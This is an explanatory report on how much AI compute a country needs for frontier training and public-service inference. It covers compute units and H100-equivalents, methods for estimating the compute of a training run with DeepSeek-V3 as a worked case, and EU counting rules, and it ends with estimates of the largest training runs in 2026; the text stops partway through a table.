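# How much compute a country needs to train frontier AI and to run AI for its public services

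## What does it mean for a country to have enough compute?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to build and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic inside such models. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and the remaining 18% in all other countries, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf are now buying chips or backing companies that buy them. Some want to train models at home, and others want to run AI in ministries, hospitals and firms without depending on a foreign supplier. A cluster that is ample for one of these purposes can be far too small for the other.

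### Training and inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training finds good values for these parameters. The developer's software has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text (a token is the unit a model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word), compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages reward the model for useful answers or correct solutions. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, which have to exchange results constantly, and ends after some weeks or months.

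Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Answering one request takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but requests keep arriving for as long as the model is in use, and in a government office most of them arrive during working hours.

Training a model requires a total amount of computation, so a country short of chips can still complete a given training run by taking longer. Inference, or running the model, requires a rate of computation, because the system has to answer requests as they arrive. *Datacenter Delusions*, a 2025 essay by Anton Leicht on national compute strategies, contrasts this with energy, since a state can fill a gas reservoir before the winter but nobody can stockpile tokens. A country could equip its whole civil service with AI without training a model itself, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model,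 meaning one whose developer has published the parameters.

Whether a country has enough compute depends on the task. A capacity threshold is the minimum amount of compute a country needs to do a particular task, so each task has its own threshold.

### Four capacity thresholds

Leicht proposes four thresholds for domestic compute. The most modest is specialised inference, which means enough compute to run at home the particular services that a country should not run abroad. He gives three reasons for keeping a service at home. Its data may be too confidential to leave the country. An interruption may be too dangerous, as with software that helps to manage a power grid or a financial market. Or the service may need very low latency, the delay between a request and its answer. A model steering a machine on a factory floor, for example, cannot run in a distant data centre. To plan for this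 threshold, a country starts by listing such services and projecting demand for them. The buildings matter as much as the chips, since a site that handles state secrets has to withstand espionage and sabotage.

A far more ambitious goal is to run all domestic inference, which means having the capacity to answer every request from a country's firms, offices and citizens. Leicht doubts that this should be the default. The amount of compute required will depend on how efficient inference becomes and on how much of their computing future systems do while answering rather than during training. Electricity and construction cost more in many advanced economies than in the Gulf, so a government might have to subsidise domestic inference, or require customers to use it, to fill the data centres. The security needed depends on the model. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters secret and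 will want proof that nobody can steal them from the foreign site. An open-weight model's parameters are already public, so a country might forgo the protections against espionage.

Narrow training means building specialised models on data that the state or its industries will not share. Examples include military models whose behaviour an adversary should not be able to predict and models of a manufacturing process. Leicht suggests that a small number of the newest chips may serve a specialised training run best, whereas older chips such as Nvidia's A100, or inference chips such as its H20, can handle general requests. He leaves open whether narrow training takes more or less compute than all domestic inference, so a country that meets one of the four thresholds does not necessarily meet those below it.

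Frontier training means training a model that matches the most capable models of its time. Leicht thinks buying every available chip is a reasonable policy for this purpose, but chips alone are not enough. The project also needs top researchers, who are scarce, and an explanation of why it should succeed where well-funded predecessors did not. In 2025, he counted xAI, the American developer of the Grok models, as perhaps the only latecomer to have caught up.

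| Capacity threshold | What it takes besides the number of chips |
|---|---|
| Specialised inference | A list of critical services with projected demand; hardened sites; short distances where latency matters |
| All domestic inference | Customers willing or obliged to buy at home; affordable power; security that suits the models in use |
| Narrow training | Proprietary data and control over it; probably a small stock of the newest chips |
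| Frontier training | Top researchers; a very large supply of chips; a reason to expect success where others failed |

Leicht argues that most national projects aim at none of the four and end up in what he calls "No Man's Land", with clusters that are too small or too unspecialised for any strategic purpose and that rent out capacity in competition with cheaper suppliers. His argument is strongest for security, staff and demand, which a government can hardly add later. It is weaker for the chips themselves, because NVIDIA sells its H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, for both training and inference, and a cluster bought for one can usually do some of the other. The essay also does not quantify the four domestic thresholds. Quantifying them requires units, which often cause confusion.

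### Units, with one H100 as the example

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour, but people confuse the two in print. South Korean rules set a limit of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as 10^26 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about a hundred billion H100 chips.

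A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, long the usual choice for training. Its peak doubles to 1,979 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, which is coarser.

NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit, each marked with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its own cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Sparsity doubles the speed only if the developer has first set half of the relevant parameters to zero in a regular pattern, which ordinary training runs do not do. Without it, the figures fall to about 990 trillion for 16-bit and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit. Because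 1,979 trillion is correct both for 16-bit with sparsity and for 8-bit without it, readers of a press release that gives only that number cannot tell which is meant.

Performance figures for the same hardware can therefore differ by a factor of four. NVIDIA advertised its DGX H100, a server with eight of these chips, at 32 petaFLOP/s (32 thousand trillion operations per second) in 8-bit. In 16-bit without sparsity, its peak is about 8 petaFLOP/s. If one government announces an "AI supercomputer" of 40 exaFLOP/s (40 million trillion operations per second) and another announces one of 10 exaFLOP/s, each may have bought 10,000 of the same chips.

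One remedy is to multiply a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. Epoch AI uses this measure, called Total Processing Performance. For the H100, the result is the same for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A more intuitive remedy is to count in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

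H100e is a good guide to training capacity but a poorer one to inference capacity, because the speed of memory and of the links between chips often limits inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that takes both into account. The world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so a count in H100e would have missed much of the gain.

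Many announcements give only megawatts, not chip numbers, and here too several figures can describe the same machine. The H100 itself draws up to 700 watts. Including its share of the processors, memory and fans in an eight-chip server brings this to 1,275 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds 14% for network switches and other equipment outside the server, for a total of 1,453 watts of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts it at 1.4 times IT power at peak operation, or about 2,030 watts per H100. These figures are all capacities. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or goes down for maintenance.

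For a cluster of 10,000 H100s the possible descriptions look like this:

| What the figure counts | Figure for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit, no sparsity | 9.9 exaFLOP/s |
| Peak speed, 8-bit, no sparsity | 19.8 exaFLOP/s |
| Peak speed, 8-bit, with sparsity | 39.6 exaFLOP/s |
| Power of the chips alone | 7 MW |
| IT power | 14.5 MW |
| Facility power at peak | about 20 MW |

Converting megawatts to chips requires guessing whether the figure is facility power or IT power, and which generation of hardware is installed. A "100 MW" data centre holds about 49,000 H100s if the figure is facility power and 69,000 if it is IT power. Nvidia's later GB200 draws 2,090 watts of IT power and counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so 100 MW of IT power would support about 121,000 H100e. The ambiguity affects even the best-documented companies. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end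 of 2025. Epoch AI considers this most likely to be IT power and estimates 1.74 million H100e, but if it is facility power, the total would be little more than a million.

### The reference run

Clusters become comparable when one asks what each could train in a fixed time under fixed conditions. The reference run lasts 100 days, uses 16-bit arithmetic and has a utilisation of 35%. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful model arithmetic; the rest goes to waiting for data, for other chips and for repairs. For one H100 the sum is:

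989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

A cluster of 10,000 H100e thus yields 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a reference run, and one of 100,000 yields ten times that. The assumptions are round numbers, and changing them changes the result in proportion. A developer that trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation would get twice as much compute from each chip, and one that trained for 50 days would get half as much. The rule also assumes that a chip is half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit, which is true of the H100. For older chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed to count H100e, so the rule gives only half the compute they can deliver.

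The run does not show whether anyone could in practice use all of a country's chips together for one job. Ten clusters of 10,000 H100e in ten cities add up to the same total as one cluster of 100,000, but they are not equivalent.

### Regulatory thresholds

Laws on AI also contain compute figures in the same unit, but these identify models that deserve scrutiny rather than how much compute a country needs. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its provider then has extra duties (European Commission, *Article 51*, as of July 2026). The Commission can amend the figure as technology changes.

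The United States set a threshold of 10^26 training operations in its AI diffusion framework, the export rules it issued in January 2025. Exporters would have needed permission to send the parameters of closed models above that threshold to most countries, while open-weight models were exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The Bureau withdrew the framework two days before companies had to comply, in its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). South Korea uses the same threshold to define "high-performance" AI, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports, and California uses it to define "frontier models". California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according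 to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

A reference run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,300 H100e, and one of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33,000. Neither is enough to train a model at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European figure of 10^25. A reference run of that size would need some 167,000 H100e. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. If regulators instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year. The capacity threshold for frontier training is also relative to the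 largest run, so it rises whenever somebody trains a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a country that needs two years to build a cluster has to plan for a run 25 times as large as today's, unless better methods or longer runs make up part of the difference.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the diffusion framework's general cap at about 50,000 advanced chips for countries outside a group of 18 close allies and partners, or 100,000 for governments that signed an agreement with Washington. A trusted national company could buy up to 320,000 over two years. American officials did not base these export caps on any estimate of what a country's hospitals or ministries would use. Leicht nevertheless found that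 most national plans in 2025 fell between 100,000 and 500,000 H100e, in line with the scrapped caps, and could find no assessment of domestic demand behind the plans.

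## How is the compute used in a training run estimated?

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so most reported totals are estimates. Compute can be estimated from the model's size and training data, which determine how much arithmetic the training requires, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because the company disclosed enough information to use both methods.

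### Counting operations

The operation count needs two numbers, the parameters (N) and the training tokens (D):

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The six in the formula is the number of operations a chip performs for each parameter when the model processes one token in training. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to reduce the error in the prediction. It calculates how the error depends on the parameter, and also how it depends on the input value, so that the same calculation can continue in the layer before. Each of these takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass takes four operations. The remaining steps, such as rescaling values between layers, are small enough to ignore. *Training Compute Thresholds*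 (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this formula for most training runs.

N stands for the parameters that take part in processing each token. In a "dense" model that means all of them. A mixture-of-experts model is different: it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its main training stage covered 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

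6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters gives an estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure. This would put the model well above the EU's regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, when its training compute is actually a third of that threshold.

### Counting chips and hours

The hardware method is the arithmetic of the reference run, applied to a real cluster:

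training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Outsiders can often find the number of chips in a press release and their peak speed in a data sheet, and training runs mostly last two to four months. Utilisation is harder to determine, though Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60% for language models. Something fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, but breakdowns may lower utilisation only slightly. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered the utilisation of Meta's Llama 3 run by about 1%.

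Other estimators assume different utilisation rates. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their estimate is for runs on Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower links between chips. For reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers, they assume 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. The European Commission uses 50% in its worked examples. Because estimated compute is proportional to utilisation, an outsider who knows exactly which chips were used and for how many hours can still be wrong by a factor of two or three.

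### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips and reports 2.788 million chip-hours. At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, that many hours could have produced at most:

2.788 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The operation count came to 3.3 × 10^24, so the chips spent about 33% of their peak on useful arithmetic.

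However, the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, while the 2.788 million hours also include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at the end. Pre-training alone took 2.664 million hours, and using that figure gives nearly 35%. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. At 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.664 million hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek reports that pre-training took less than two months.

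DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and an H100's peak in 8-bit is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation drops to about 17%, because the same 343 trillion or so useful operations per second on each chip are compared with a maximum of 1,979 trillion instead of 989 trillion. Neither peak is exactly right, because the run mixed both precisions. The utilisation figure has to be multiplied by the same peak it was calculated from, since multiplying the 33% by the 8-bit peak would double the estimate to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

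Even the H800's peak 8-bit speed is uncertain. Denain and Wu use 1,513 trillion operations per second, which is not double their 16-bit figure, but they also write that the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100.

| Chip-hours counted | Peak speed used (trillion FLOP/s) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| All stages, 2.788 million | 989 (16-bit) | 33% |
| Pre-training, 2.664 million | 989 (16-bit) | 35% |
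| Pre-training, 2.664 million | 1,979 (8-bit, as for the H100) | 17% |
| Pre-training, 2.664 million | 1,513 (8-bit, as in Denain and Wu) | 23% |

This is more a plausibility check than a second measurement, because the utilisation is calculated from the operation count. Without the token count, an outsider who assumed 20 to 60% utilisation would have estimated the run at between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The check can still catch large errors. For example, if all 671 billion parameters had been active, the chips would have had to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak.

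The two methods generally agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues applied both to 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found a difference of at most a factor of two. DeepSeek-V3 also supports the 35% figure used in the reference run, at least for a well-engineered project. Training the model in such a run would take about 1,100 H100e, which many countries could obtain.

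### What the totals leave out

The formula 6ND counts the work of multiplying tokens by the model's parameters. It leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with those before it, and this work grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, so the simple formula is about 6% too low. They advise using a longer formula if developers start to train mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more. Estimates based on chip-hours already include attention.

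Reinforcement learning causes larger errors in the estimate. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Each token the model writes requires a forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter, or 2N. A token that the model writes and then learns from takes 8N operations instead of 6N. A token in a rejected answer takes 2N and never appears among the training tokens.

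Leaving out post-training hardly changes the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, because it took only 0.2% of the hours. For DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute. Their extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used roughly 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. The hardware method includes such work if the developer logs the chips that do it. But those chips run at lower utilisation than in pre-training, so applying the pre-training percentage to them overstates the number of operations.

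Some of the compute needed to develop a model is used outside the training run. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. DeepSeek, for example, used a model of the R1 series to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason, and the 2.788 million hours do not include training that R1 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that they also exclude earlier research and the experiments in which DeepSeek tested its design choices. Denain and Wu find that final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at the three companies they examined. The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore a fair measure of the arithmetic that produced DeepSeek-V3's parameters, but it understates the compute a country would need to develop a similar model from scratch.

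### How the EU tells developers to count

Under the AI Act, what counts toward a training run's total compute can determine whether a developer has extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the counting rules. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

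For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for anything that directly changes the parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for generating synthetic data that the developer keeps private. Rejected samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. If a developer merges several models into one, the compute that went into each of them also counts.

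The list of things that developers may leave out is longer:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody can reliably tell it from other public text;
- testing the finished model, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the staff learned something;
- training a "parent" model from which the new model learns;
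- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

The last item matters for the hardware method. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, so a chip's activity counter would record that work twice.

Developers may use either the operation count or the hardware method. They must document their assumptions, and their estimate must be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30%. All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so training in 8-bit does not lower the total. The Commission limits 6ND to large dense models, for which attention adds little compute. Its definition of "large" seems to contain an error. It compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, so a model with a billion parameters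 would count as large for any input shorter than 12 billion tokens. The Commission probably meant to use the width of the model's layers instead of the number of parameters.

Under these rules, DeepSeek would exclude the compute used to train its teacher model, R1, but include the compute spent generating R1's answers for DeepSeek-V3, provided it kept those answers private. Including it would be unlikely to change DeepSeek-V3's status, because the total would have to triple to reach 10^25 FLOP.

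Erben and colleagues recommend instead leaving out the compute used to generate any synthetic data that could also train other models. They argue that such data resembles any other dataset, and that a company that buys it should not end up with a lower total than one that makes it. They concede that the AI Act itself lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission's compromise follows the law more closely, but it oddly allows a developer to lower its official total by publishing its data.

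Many national projects adapt an existing model. According to the European Commission, those who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or a reference run on some 370 H100e. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

### Checking a declared total

A regulator has little to compare such a number with, so Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both an operation count and a hardware estimate, and that the regulator average the two. Their main text recommends the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean, but the estimates typically differ by a factor of 1.4, in which case the choice changes the result by about 1%. A difference of more than a factor of ten indicates an error.

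This would expose only crude errors or falsehoods. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer could understate its total by a third without attracting attention. A developer could also invent figures that are consistent. Electricity use provides a partial check, because dividing the energy used by the power per chip gives the chip-hours. If DeepSeek's H800s drew as much power as H100s, which need 1,453 watts of IT power each, the 2.788 million hours would correspond to about 4 gigawatt-hours at full load. If the meter showed three times that amount, the difference would need explaining.

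Cloud companies, which rent out much of the hardware, have better evidence. For billing, they record how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and a typical utilisation gives an upper limit on the compute used in the customer's training run. But a customer can split its work among several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same firm as their cloud provider. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission would need other governments' help to get records from them.

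Finding a run that nobody has declared is harder still. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, requiring chip sellers to report large sales, and mapping big clusters with satellite images and other sources. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit. Regulators could also look more closely at any model that performs far better on tests than its declared compute would suggest. Chips that securely log their own work would provide much stronger assurance, but Erben and colleagues considered that technology not yet available in 2025.

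### Models whose makers disclose nothing

Most leading developers publish neither parameters nor tokens nor chip-hours. Epoch AI nevertheless maintains estimates for their models and grades its confidence in each. Its list from mid-2025 contains 33 models that it believes exceeded 10^25 FLOP:

| Confidence grade | Models | Typical evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Published parameters and tokens, or known chips and training time | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
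| Low-precision | 14 | Benchmark scores, remarks about cost, partial hardware details | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Speculative | 10 | Comparison with related models and with the developer's resources | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

A developer's passing remark can be enough for a rough estimate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The startup Inflection claimed that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, so an estimate based on that claim depends on an estimate of GPT-4's compute.

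Where no such clue exists, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the score of the model with undisclosed compute, and takes the median across benchmarks. Because better methods let newer models reach the same score with less compute, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

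Epoch AI tested the procedure on models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it. Epoch AI does not use the procedure for reasoning models. These models improve their scores by computing longer when they answer, so the usual link between score and training compute may not hold.

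That exception rules out the method for the models of most interest. Epoch AI gives no specific estimate for eight of the ten speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concludes only that training each one probably took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, rests on a chain of comparisons. Based on benchmarks and a remark about cost, Epoch AI thinks Anthropic trained the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it. Opus 4 is larger than the Sonnet models, so its training probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reference run, the lower end requires about 17,000 H100e and the upper end 67,000. A government that wanted to match Opus 4 could not tell from this estimate how large a cluster to buy within that range, and estimates for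 the newest models are at least as uncertain.

### One model, two power figures

Errors also arise when officials convert training compute into power and money. In an evidence annex to the Compute Roadmap, Britain's national plan for AI infrastructure, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) estimates that training a model like GPT-4 takes between 10 and 100 megawatts. But the department also puts the "implied training cost" of GPT-4 in the UK at about £9.5 billion, because it assumes that training requires a 1-gigawatt data centre, ten to a hundred times the power it estimated.

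The footnotes show how DSIT reached £9.5 billion. Drawing on work by the consultancy McKinsey, it adds a training cost of £32 million to the cost of operating a 1 GW data centre for a year, at £9.50 per watt. The training run accounts for about 0.3% of the total, and the rest is the cost of operating the data centre, whatever it is used for.

The lower power figure is much more plausible. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips. The A100 draws less power than the H100, but even at the H100's 1,453 watts, the cluster would have needed only 36 megawatts of IT power. DSIT itself mentions 35 megawatts for Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI believes took more than twice as much compute to train as GPT-4.

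DSIT's comparison between countries still holds despite the mistake, because a year of operation costs about 13% more per watt in London than in Virginia, whatever the size of the site. But the mistake does make the headline price wrong. At £9.50 per watt, a site of 10 to 100 megawatts costs between £95 million and £950 million a year, and a three-month run would cost a quarter of that.

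## How much compute does one frontier training run take now?

A frontier training run in late 2026 takes about 10^27 FLOP, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that. The leading developers have not published totals for their newest models, so this figure is based on an estimate for a 2025 model, a chip count that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, and an inference about Anthropic that is hard to reconcile with a statement by one of its executives.

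### The largest runs so far

The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 167,000 H100e in a reference run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some outsiders believed xAI had reached 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26.

OpenAI has probably trained something larger since. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, it said the training run was its largest ever and had used more than 100,000 GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip, at its Stargate site in Texas. An OpenAI research vice-president said these chips did the pre-training, according to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Grace Blackwell chips in the 72-chip NVLink configuration.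 That fits OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*, which lists GB200 systems at the site. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives Huang's figure as 100,000 server racks, but that would be 7.2 million chips drawing some 15 gigawatts, about eight times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so 100,000 of them make 253,000 H100e. In a reference run they would deliver:

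253,000 × 3 × 10^21 FLOP ≈ 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP

OpenAI has not disclosed the run's precision, utilisation or length. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a length of 90 to 120 days without a source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion does not independently confirm that range, because it is the number of chips multiplied by those same days and an hourly price of $2.50 to $3.50. A 90-day run in 16-bit precision at 20% utilisation would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a 120-day run in 8-bit at 35% would use 1.8 × 10^27. Reinforcement learning after pre-training would add to these totals.

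The operation count would not help much here even if OpenAI published the number of parameters, because Astra reportedly passes each token through some of its layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks this "looping" is a minor tweak, but it makes the formula 6ND inaccurate. The formula assumes six operations per parameter for each token, whereas a parameter used twice on every token requires twelve. Looping does not affect the hardware method.

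For Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, a higher figure is in circulation: about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone. The reasoning starts from power. If a leading developer had 1 to 2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, it could perhaps spare 300 megawatts for one pre-training run. That is enough for 200,000 H100s, or for about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Over three months, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation, the H100s would yield:

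200,000 × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 92 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The second step is to check whether a developer could sensibly use that much compute. Developers try to balance parameters against training tokens, since too few of either wastes chips. For a mixture-of-experts model that activates one parameter in eight, about 120 tokens per active parameter seems to be a good ratio. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens, so this ratio gives 720N². A budget of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP then corresponds to 1.3 trillion active parameters, about 10 trillion parameters in total and 160 trillion tokens. To answer requests quickly, such a model has to fit into the memory of a few closely linked chips. A rack of 72 GB200s has about 14 terabytes. If half of that holds parameters at four bits each, the rack can hold 14 trillion.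 An eight-chip H100 server can hold little more than half a trillion, so a model of this size would have been very slow and expensive to run two years earlier.

So Anthropic could have trained and sold such a model in 2026. Whether it did depends on the 300-megawatt figure, which is a guess about how the company divided its chips. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. The largest models are the most likely exceptions, but prices suggest that they may not have taken thirteen times that much. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.6. If it has twice as many active parameters, and training compute grows with the square of that number, it took about four times as much compute.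 If Opus 4.6 took less than 10^26 FLOP, Mythos 5 would then have taken less than 4 × 10^26. Prices also reflect profit margins, so this evidence is weak too, but it suggests a smaller training run than the 300-megawatt guess does.

No numerical estimate for Claude Fable 5 is reliable enough to repeat. Anthropic said nothing about its size. Simon Willison, a software developer who tests new models, inferred only that it was large, perhaps the largest from any company, based on its speed, its price and the obscure facts in its answers.

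| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e in a reference run | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 167,000 | Epoch AI's estimate | Medium |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-training | 4 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27 | 130,000 to 610,000 | Number and type of chips disclosed; the rest assumed | Medium to low |
| Claude Mythos 5, pre-training | 1.3 × 10^27 | 435,000 | A guess at the power available | Low |
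| Claude Fable 5 | No estimate | – | Speed, price and knowledge | – |

### How the assumptions change the number of chips

The hardware estimate for Mythos 5 starts from 200,000 H100s, yet the table converts its result into 435,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from precision, because the estimate uses the chips' 8-bit speed and the reference run their 16-bit speed. Other assumptions matter just as much:

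| Conditions | H100e for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | H100e for 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run (100 days, 16-bit, 35%) | 167,000 | 435,000 |
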